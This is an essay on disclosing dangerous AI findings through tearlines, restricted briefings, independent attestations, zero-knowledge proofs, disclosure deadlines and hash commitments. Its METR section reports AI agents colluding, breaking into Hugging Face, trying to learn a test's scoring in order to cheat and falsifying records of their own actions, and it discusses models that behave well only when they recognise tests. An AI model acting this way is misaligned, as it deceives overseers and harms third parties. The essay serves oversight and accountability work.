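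US intelligence agencies do this routinely, because a police chief may need a warning from a secret report that the chief isn't allowed to read. They write a tearline, a part of the report that gives its substance without revealing sources or methods. The name comes from the line on paper reports that showed where a reader could tear off the part that was safe to pass on.

### The rules for tearlines

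The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set the rules in its 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The most important rule is that a tearline's facts and judgments must be consistent with the original report. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) applies the same rule to confidence levels and the language of probability. Suppose a secret report says a gang will possibly use AI to rob museums, with low confidence because the claim comes from one informer. The tearline can leave out the informer, but it can't change "possibly" to "probably" or omit the low confidence.

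Agencies can leave several kinds of information out of a tearline, including anything that identifies a source and anything a foreign government shared on condition that it stayed secret. The list doesn't include the method of attack, although the head of an agency can get permission to exempt more. Tearlines mainly protect how the agency learned of the attack, whereas an AI developer that copies the format has to protect how the attack works and can usually be much more open about how it found out.

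When agencies pass on raw reports about specific American targets or methods of attack, they must also say how credible the source is, even if the answer is "undetermined". An AI company could similarly say whether anyone outside the company has repeated its test.

Recipients can ask for more than the tearline contains and can suggest wording. Under the directive, an agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. If it refuses, it must explain why, and the recipient can appeal to the head of the agency. The directive doesn't show how often agencies meet these deadlines, but it gives recipients someone to ask and a deadline after which they can complain, which most AI warnings don't.

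### Writing the public version first

ODNI tells analysts to decide before publication whether they are writing for a particular customer or a general audience. People writing AI warnings should go further and write the public version first, to see how much the publishable evidence can support. If they start with the full report and delete the hazardous parts, they can easily remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in.

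Suppose a company finds that its AI model can steal parcels by phone. It might publish this:

> Our model can persuade parcel companies' automated phone lines to send a delivery to a different address. It succeeded in 31 of 50 calls to three companies that had agreed to the test. Nobody outside our company has repeated the test. Parcel companies should ask for a code from the customer's order before changing an address. We have left out the recordings, the wording that worked and the companies' names. Parcel companies and consumer regulators can ask our security team for the recordings and wording. We will answer within seven days and explain any refusal.

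The restricted briefing would add the recordings and the wording. It shouldn't claim that the model can fool almost every parcel company, because the AI company has tested only three. If one of the three had blocked every call, the public summary should include that too, since it would show that a defence exists.

Listing the omissions lets readers know what they can ask for and stops them from assuming that the summary is complete. It may also make some of them curious, as the ban on *Spycatcher* did, so the author should describe what is missing in general terms. "We have left out the recordings" is less likely to tempt readers to look for the missing material than "we have left out the one sentence that works every time".

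### How auditors publish reports they have to keep secret

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) often has to report to Congress on weaknesses that agencies want to keep secret. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2015) describes how GAO came to publish the titles of its restricted reports. Not everyone in Congress wanted this, and the issue took about a year to resolve. GAO's *Restricted Reports* lists those issued since 30 September 2014, except for any whose titles are themselves classified. Many also have a public version with the secret parts removed.

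The list lets congressional staff ask for a report they would otherwise not know about. An AI company could publish a similar list of its restricted findings, with a bland title for each, the date and the kinds of people it briefed.

GAO's system has a serious weakness: the agency under audit decides what is sensitive, and it could be tempted to classify a finding because it is embarrassing. AI companies that decide what outside testers may publish about them have the same temptation. But GAO has some protections that most of those testers lack. It has a legal right to see agency records and doesn't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get them. If an agency disagrees with a finding, GAO prints both positions.

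GAO also plans for leaks. When a draft is especially sensitive, GAO may let officials read it only with GAO staff present and then collect every copy. A member of Congress who requested a report can ask GAO to delay publishing it for up to 30 days. If someone leaks the report before then, GAO reserves the right to publish it immediately, so that the leaked version isn't the only one available. The possibility of a leak is another good reason to have the public half of a paired disclosure ready before the first briefing.

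### Who learned what about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic doesn't seem to have been ready for its private warnings to become public in March 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the company was privately warning top government officials that an unreleased model, Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described the model as "far ahead" of any other in cyber capabilities. The public got the alarming conclusion before Anthropic had published any evidence for it.

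Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark held a closed meeting with members of the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 March. The meeting may have had nothing to do with Mythos. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that they discussed how people can copy advanced AI systems and how countries share sensitive technology.

In April Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI separately briefed the committee's staff. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* cites a committee aide as saying these briefings were classified. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* describes what seems to be the same event only as "closed". The difference matters because repeating what was said may be a crime if the briefings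 were classified rather than just closed.

On 13 May Anthropic showed committee members a live demonstration. An aide told Government Executive that the demonstration let them see how AI can find software flaws and reason through them (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). Several of the most relevant members missed it, including the committee's top Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. CyberScoop reported the same day that committee Democrats were asking for a classified briefing too.

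| When (2026) | Audience | What they are known to have received |
|---|---|---|
| March | Top government officials | A private warning that the model made large-scale cyberattacks more likely |
| March | The public | News of that warning, and claims from a leaked draft |
| April | Glasswing partners | The model itself |
| April | The public | An announcement that the model was too dangerous for general release |
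| 23 April | House committee staff | A briefing on the model and the risks to critical infrastructure |
| By 13 May | The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee | A briefing from the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| 13 May | House committee members | A live demonstration, and answers to their questions |

Most entries for private audiences come from unnamed aides or officials, and these entries name the subjects discussed but not the findings. Outsiders can't tell whether the officials heard the same conclusions as the public, stated with the same confidence. Anthropic could have fixed much of this by publishing, after each briefing, a paragraph listing its main claims.

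Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, later gave a more vivid account of a closed demonstration. According to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), the company had the model look for a weakness in a banking system and take money from accounts. The model succeeded, then found and fixed the same weakness.

Watching a model empty a bank account is probably more persuasive than reading a score, but one success doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Committee members would also need to know whether the account was at a real bank or in a system Anthropic built for the demonstration, and how much help the model had. Anthropic could publish the success rate and these details without helping anyone steal money.

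### "Almost all of our classified systems"

The Senate briefing led to a much more alarming claim. In May Senator Mark Warner would say only that he and Senator Tom Cotton had heard about Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. On 11 June Warner told a Senate hearing, citing Rudd, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours".

An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies had tested the model with Anthropic, and that it found certain flaws within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The official didn't rule out that the model got in later, so Warner may have been right that it broke in but wrong about how quickly. The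 NSA declined to comment.

The Economist quoted Warner, and people on social media turned the quote into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. In Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, says it would be a mistake to read the quote literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out those caveats.

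Warner used the claim to argue for mandatory testing of AI models before release. That may be a good policy, but voters couldn't judge how strongly the secret tests supported it. They had one sentence from a private briefing, without the test conditions or any measure of confidence, and no official version to compare it with.

The NSA could have prevented some of this by giving the senators a sentence they were allowed to repeat. The sentence might have said that staff had used an AI model to test classified networks, that the model had found weaknesses in some of them within hours, and whether anyone had used those weaknesses to break in. This would have told foreign spies that the networks had weaknesses, which is a real drawback. But the agency should have expected a senator who had just heard something this frightening to talk about it, especially if he was in the middle of an argument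 about AI policy.

### Turning nuclear secrets into warning signs

A restricted briefing can also give a company information it can use to build safeguards. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, knows which questions would worry a weapons designer. Anthropic needed to recognise those questions in conversations with Claude, but the NNSA couldn't share classified information to explain why they were worrying.

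NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators, signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, and announced the result in August 2025.

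Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' conversations to test the classifier, so it made up conversations, starting from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 invented prompts. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process.

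Anthropic published the results without the indicators. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic didn't point it out, but these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, so a set of 300 would have had only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false alarm rate could be nearly 4%.

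In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear technology are harmless, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the false-positive rate is low. If 10 conversations in 10,000 are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and raise about 200 false alarms. Anthropic found false alarms, including some about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

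Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the project "security theater". She argues that a model can only be as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is pointless. A classifier might still be useful for spotting people trying to build a weapon, whether or not Claude can help them. But her argument exposes a gap in the public part of the disclosure, which covers how well Anthropic can detect dangerous questions but not how dangerous Claude's answers would have been. The NNSA could publish a one-line judgment on that, with its level of confidence, and keep the tests secret.

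The arrangement also depends on the company and the government staying on good terms. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Energy Department began reviewing its contracts with Anthropic after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A company that already has the indicators can keep using them, but it may need the agency's help to update them.

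### The bird flu papers

The NNSA dealt with only one company, whereas in 2011 the US government tried and failed to design a restricted disclosure for scientists worldwide.

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government said it would find a way to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need for them.

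Nobody had worked out who would keep the details, who would approve researchers to see them, or how to stop those researchers from passing them on. The law made this harder. If a US agency held the full papers, someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. US export controls exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, so Americans might have needed a licence to send the withheld details abroad.

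Many of the people who most needed the details were abroad. Health laboratories in Indonesia and Egypt, where people were catching H5N1, could have used the details to look for dangerous changes in local viruses. Countries like these also supply the virus samples on which flu research depends, and they might reasonably have objected if Americans decided whether they could see the results. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing incomplete versions quickly.

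It was also too late to keep everything secret. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta the previous September, before the board made its recommendation.

In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had made the viruses look less dangerous than some people had feared. For instance, Fouchier's paper now said more clearly that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

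The details may have been harmful. A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and by then a restricted version was no longer a realistic option. The board's first recommendation had also made it public that the papers contained something worth hiding. Anyone who plans to withhold details from a public warning should therefore set up the restricted briefing first, including the lawyers' answers and the list of people who can approve a request. If that proves impossible, it is much better to find out before announcing that details are being withheld.

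### Unequal access and salesmanship

Even when a restricted channel works, it may leave out people who need it. According to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, about 200 organisations in 15 countries were in Project Glasswing by late May. The NSA had access to Mythos, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly lacked full access. A small water company is also less likely than a large company to have someone who can attend a secret briefing and understand it.

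Outside testers can also lose access to the models. The June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models barred foreign nationals from using them. The International Business Times article *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that allied governments lost access without warning, though they kept the earlier Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-qualified outside testers, was among those that lost access, so it could no longer check private claims about the newest models.

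The people giving a briefing may also have something to gain from it. When Anthropic showed Mythos to the House committee, it was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Members asked about this at the session. Afterward, the committee aide said what members saw had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models, a conclusion that favored Anthropic.

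None of this shows that the demonstration was misleading. The NSA had tested the model itself, and its leader seems to have been alarmed too. In June, however, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models for the same work, though some worked for companies that also had commercial interests. The committee would have learned more if one of these experts or executives had attended.

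Legislators don't need technical knowledge to ask for a comparison. If a company shows them its new model robbing a bank, they can ask the company to repeat the demonstration with an older model that anyone can already use. If the older model also succeeds, the bank's security needs fixing whether or not anyone buys the new model.

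## Having independent experts vouch for evidence kept private

A company that calls its own model dangerous and withholds the evidence is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and it released the full model later that year. Security experts raised similar doubts about Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, telling the government that the models were not uniquely good at hacking.

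Companies can also have reasons to hide a danger. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

One remedy is an attestation, in which an independent party that has seen the withheld evidence publicly states what it supports. Under STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a model report can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if the developer confirms in the report that it gave that detail to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about it.

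The rule sets no minimum quality for the statement. In an invented example elsewhere in the standard, a developer writes that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk rating. Readers don't learn who the experts were or what they saw, and they have only the developer's word for what the experts concluded.

### What an attestation should include

For the company whose model redirected parcels by phone in 31 of 50 test calls, but which withheld the recordings, two outside experts might publish this under their own names:

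> We investigate telephone fraud for two banks. The AI company paid our train fares but no fee. We listened to all 50 recordings, and the phone records show that the company made no other calls. We are almost certain that the model got the address changed in 31 of them. We asked to repeat the test with an older model that anyone can use, and the company refused. One of us thinks the new model would fool most parcel companies, but the other thinks a test on three of them can't show that. The company could remove customers' details from this statement, and removed one address, but it could not change or block anything else.

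The experts endorse a number, which is much safer than endorsing the company's description of its model. The refusal matters most to anyone who suspects that the warning is marketing. Parcel companies have a problem whether or not the new model made it worse, but nobody can tell if it did without the comparison.

Disagreements about a rating are also worth reporting, because they can show readers that it was a close call. STREAM asks developers to report notable disagreements about their results, and gives a made-up example in which three of eight safety staff dispute a risk rating and an outside panel then backs the rating by two to one.

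The most detailed reviews so far have checked a company's claim that the risk is low, which is harder than confirming a danger.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave the evaluation organisation METR the full report and a draft of an internal review. METR also asked the company to confirm ten assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

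Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because it might teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can lead a company to revise its claims, as well as lend them credibility.

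METR also wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one volunteer, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but METR told readers that there was only one, and that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

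METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and shows how a reviewer can assess redactions without revealing their contents. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the company.

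Anthropic had removed five passages. It labelled four as intellectual property, and METR mostly agreed, although one of them was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR would have cited operational security as well. METR thought that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. Readers who saw only that passages were missing might have assumed that all five contained something dangerous.

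METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disagreed with the evidence on two major points. It thought the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. Anthropic had disclosed this in its own model report, but METR explained that it mattered because the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

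METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer vouching for a model before its release wouldn't have that reassurance.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names all three. It reports that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

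They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could cheat. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

The investigators planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a wider set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check for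 other reviewers to copy, because it tests whether the company's selection left out relevant material.

METR still had less access than it wants for a thorough investigation. The first column below comes from The Decoder, which reported METR's wishes after the incident:

| Access METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | Not the main one, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted |
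| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope, along with how the behaviour arose in training |

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would probably care most about those three issues.

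OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026) covered both reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, under a headline about what OpenAI "still hasn't disclosed". METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims, though a reader could easily take METR's report as an endorsement of it.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained the main model. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. Every attestation with redactions should include a statement like that, if the experts can honestly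 make it.

Another problem, which will become more common, was that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents because the transcripts were so long. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught them making errors, and saw no sign of lying but couldn't rule it out.

### Proving a software flaw without revealing it

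For some claims about software, a mathematical proof can replace part of an expert's review. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) write in *Cheesecloth* that publishing a flaw could harm users, but a company told privately may ignore it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a researcher show that a flaw exists without revealing it, even to the person checking the proof.

Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

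A proof about software uses the same logic with much harder mathematics:

1. The researcher and the checker agree on the exact program and on what counts as a failure, such as the program revealing data it should keep private.
2. The researcher privately runs the program on the input that makes it fail, and records every step.
3. A tool turns the claim into equations. They have a solution only if some input makes the program, following its own rules, end in the agreed failure.
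4. The researcher proves that she has a solution without showing it. The checker's random challenges work like the hidden swaps, and would almost certainly expose someone who was bluffing.

Cuéllar and colleagues produced such proofs for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, and for a flaw in the media software FFmpeg. Both flaws were already well known and affected old versions of the software, so the proofs tested the method but didn't warn anyone of a new danger.

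The technique works especially well for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that a researcher could prove that a secret series of transactions would drain someone's funds. The public would see only short codes representing the ledger before and after. The proof uses the same rules as the real network, so the attack would also work there. For ordinary software, *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) calls the idea attractive in theory but says it still involves various engineering problems.

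Even a perfect proof can create an attention hazard. Attackers learn from it which program has a flaw and roughly what kind, so they know the flaw is worth looking for. A researcher should therefore usually send the proof to the software's developer first, and to a regulator if the developer does nothing.

The technique can't do the same for a claim about biology, because it can only prove statements written in exact, formal terms. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026), for example, shows how to prove that a secret program meets a public specification, but someone has to write that specification. Nobody can write one that settles whether a modified virus would spread between people, or whether a beginner could follow a chatbot's laboratory advice. A proof might show that a chatbot's secret answer scored nine out of ten from a public grading program, but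 not that the program was right about the virus. That would take an experiment, and readers would have to trust whoever ran it.

A proof that a software flaw exists also doesn't show the wider risk, such as how many hospitals use the program or whether criminals will attack them.

### Trusting the checkers instead

Critics can fairly say that an attestation replaces trust in a company with trust in its reviewers. "Independent experts agree that the risk is very low" would be a true summary of METR's review of Opus 4.6, but would leave out the significant problems METR found in the reasoning. Reviewers are easier to trust when they publish their reasons and have a record of catching mistakes, such as Anthropic's answer about training pressure. But some of METR's conclusions rest on private correspondence that nobody else can check. For a decision as serious as restricting a model, a second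 team should review the same evidence separately.

Reviewers also depend on companies for access. METR writes that it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This is a good reason for governments to give some reviewers a legal right of access.

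The power to block a review is more worrying than the power to edit it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of Opus 4.6, although METR only reworded one minor point. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw without the public finding out. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. If ten companies joined a scheme like this and the three with the worst results withdrew, the public would read seven reassuring reviews without knowing that three companies had left.

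Companies and reviewers can fix much of this by announcing a review before it starts. Throughout its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR was allowed by Anthropic to say publicly that the review was happening, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not veto publication.

The shortage of qualified experts is harder to fix. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another section of an Anthropic risk report, on AI that automates research. METR lists two more reviews of Anthropic's work in October and November, and a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in between. If METR tends to miss some kind of problem, it may have missed it in all of this work. Its experience with AI agents also doesn't qualify it to judge a claim about viruses, so a company would need different experts for that.

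Experts can save time by checking a random sample. Suppose a company says that 200 withheld conversations are harmless, but 20 of them are dangerous. An expert who reads 20 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the dangerous ones. The expert has to choose the sample, though, because a company that wanted to hide the dangerous conversations could pick 20 harmless ones.

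## Releasing details after a delay

Some evidence only needs to stay secret for a while. If a researcher finds a way to open one brand of hotel door lock, the details are dangerous until hotels have changed their locks. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

The deadline matters because companies often put off repairs that nobody else knows they need. Google used to let software makers decide when its researchers could publish. Project Zero (2019), written by the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gave companies 90 days before publishing the details. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under this rule, and companies had fixed all but 95 before the details came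 out. One company responded 40% faster than before to reports about the same product, though other changes over those years may have contributed.

From 2021, Project Zero also gave users time to install each fix. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a company fixes a flaw on day 47 and the team publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77. If the company had no fix by day 90, the team normally published the details anyway.

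### Shorter deadlines

AI makes it harder to keep a flaw secret for 90 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Attackers with similar tools may be finding the same ones. She argues that waiting 30 days after a fix to release details creates "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from its patch almost immediately.

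On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the new schedule. Anthropic announced its own changes three days later, which Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out:

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the end of 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
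| Deadline in 2027 | 60 days from 2 February | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from 1 January |
| Deadline in 2028 | 30 days from 3 January | No further change announced |
| Extra wait after a fix | None | Usually 30 days before full technical details |

Project Zero's new rule is stricter for companies that fix flaws slowly, but not for those that fix them quickly. A company that fixes a flaw on day 83 now has seven days before the details come out, instead of 30, while one that fixes it on day 47 has 43 days.

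Anthropic's own research is an argument against its extra wait. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote working attacks without human help, from only a known flaw's reference number and a pointer to its patch. But most attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, so waiting still keeps the details from less capable ones. It also keeps the details from defenders who want to check that a patch works.

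A short deadline only helps if companies can meet it. Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that they might fix flaws the team had reported before more serious ones from other people. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". That seems most likely for volunteers, who can't hire anyone to help.

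### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notice lists the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that many flaws are in parts that other companies build into their products. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers pass it on to their customers. Phone makers can learn from the notice that they should expect a fix.

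The team withholds technical details, test code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Willis argues that the notices don't help attackers, because everyone knows that complicated software has flaws.

This is a good argument about a single notice for a large product, but it is weaker for a small product. A commenter in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), an online discussion of the practice, points out that a small project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could be security fixes. Anyone who has seen the notice can look through them and probably find the real fix before users install it.

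The argument is also weaker when many notices are about the same product. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unfixed flaws that hadn't reached their deadlines. Twenty-five were in Apple's image codecs, the software that encodes and decodes images. That could help an attacker decide where to look.

A much vaguer notice went wrong in 2008. The researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Attackers could have used the flaw to send a bank's customers to a fake website. Kaminsky told the main software makers privately, and they released patches together on 8 July. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw, and promised to give the details at a conference on 6 August.

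On 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a nearly correct guess about the flaw. The security company Matasano then accidentally published an explanation confirming it. Kaminsky had privately briefed people there after they doubted the flaw was new. Matasano soon removed the post, but copies had spread, and attack code was public within days. Network operators had 13 days to install the patch before the details came out, instead of the planned 29.

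Kaminsky withheld details of the method that guessers wanted, but he gave them strong reasons to guess because there was a single important flaw, a patch to study, and a set date for publishing the details. By contrast, most of Project Zero's notices describe a routine report and come before there is a patch. An AI company that announces "our model has found an astonishing weakness in online banking, details next month" is closer to Kaminsky's position. It should prepare for the details to come out early, because some readers will start guessing at once.

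### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic runs a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in open-source software. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic doesn't name the product at first. Before it reports a flaw, it publishes only a date and a long code that stands for the details. After the report, it adds how serious the flaw seems. When the disclosure period ends, it names the product and the type of flaw.

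Anthropic gives these counts for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to software maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The share of real flaws patched may be higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review and some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the total number of reports fell in November after the company discovered that many were duplicates.

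The code in each entry is a hash commitment, which lets people check later that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the details. Suppose a tester discovers that an AI model can open one of the ten smart locks on sale. She wants to prove later that she knew this today, without telling burglars which lock it is:

1. She writes, "The Wombat lock opens."
2. She adds a long random value, such as 32 characters that a computer has picked.
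3. She puts the whole text through a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. Even a small change to the text gives a completely different code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to a text like hers, or find a second text with the same code.
4. She publishes the code and keeps the text secret.
5. Once Wombat has fixed its lock, she publishes the sentence and the random value. Anyone can put them through the same function and see whether the code matches.

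Without the random value, a burglar could write her sentence with each of the ten brand names, make a code from each version, and see which one matched hers. With a 128-bit random value, the burglar would also have to guess which of about 340 trillion trillion trillion values she used.

Anthropic puts a technical description of the flaw and the steps for reproducing it into its codes, and nobody is likely to guess that text word for word. It doesn't list a random value among the contents. A short warning about an AI capability would be much easier to guess, so its author should add a random value.

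A matching code proves that the text existed when the code became public. As the website Kalzumeus explains, the code has to be kept where nobody can edit it. The commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the code appeared. Readers who don't want to rely on the company should use the day someone outside it first saved a copy of the code.

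The code doesn't prove that the claim is true or serious. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind their 7,349 codes could be empty, and readers can't check until Anthropic publishes the details.

Someone could also cheat by making ten commitments, one for each brand of lock, and revealing only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a code from its ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. Anyone judging a revealed commitment should ask how many others the author made.

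A commitment is most useful when an independent expert has reviewed the evidence. The expert can state that the evidence is convincing and include the commitment's code in the statement. When the evidence is released, readers can check that it is what the expert saw.

### Two delays in biology

Researchers from Microsoft and Twist Bioscience found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA screening software often missed them. They tested this on computers and didn't make the proteins. A fairly small number of companies could fix the weakness. The researchers worked privately with the people who write the screening software, and published in *Science* in October 2025, after updates were available.

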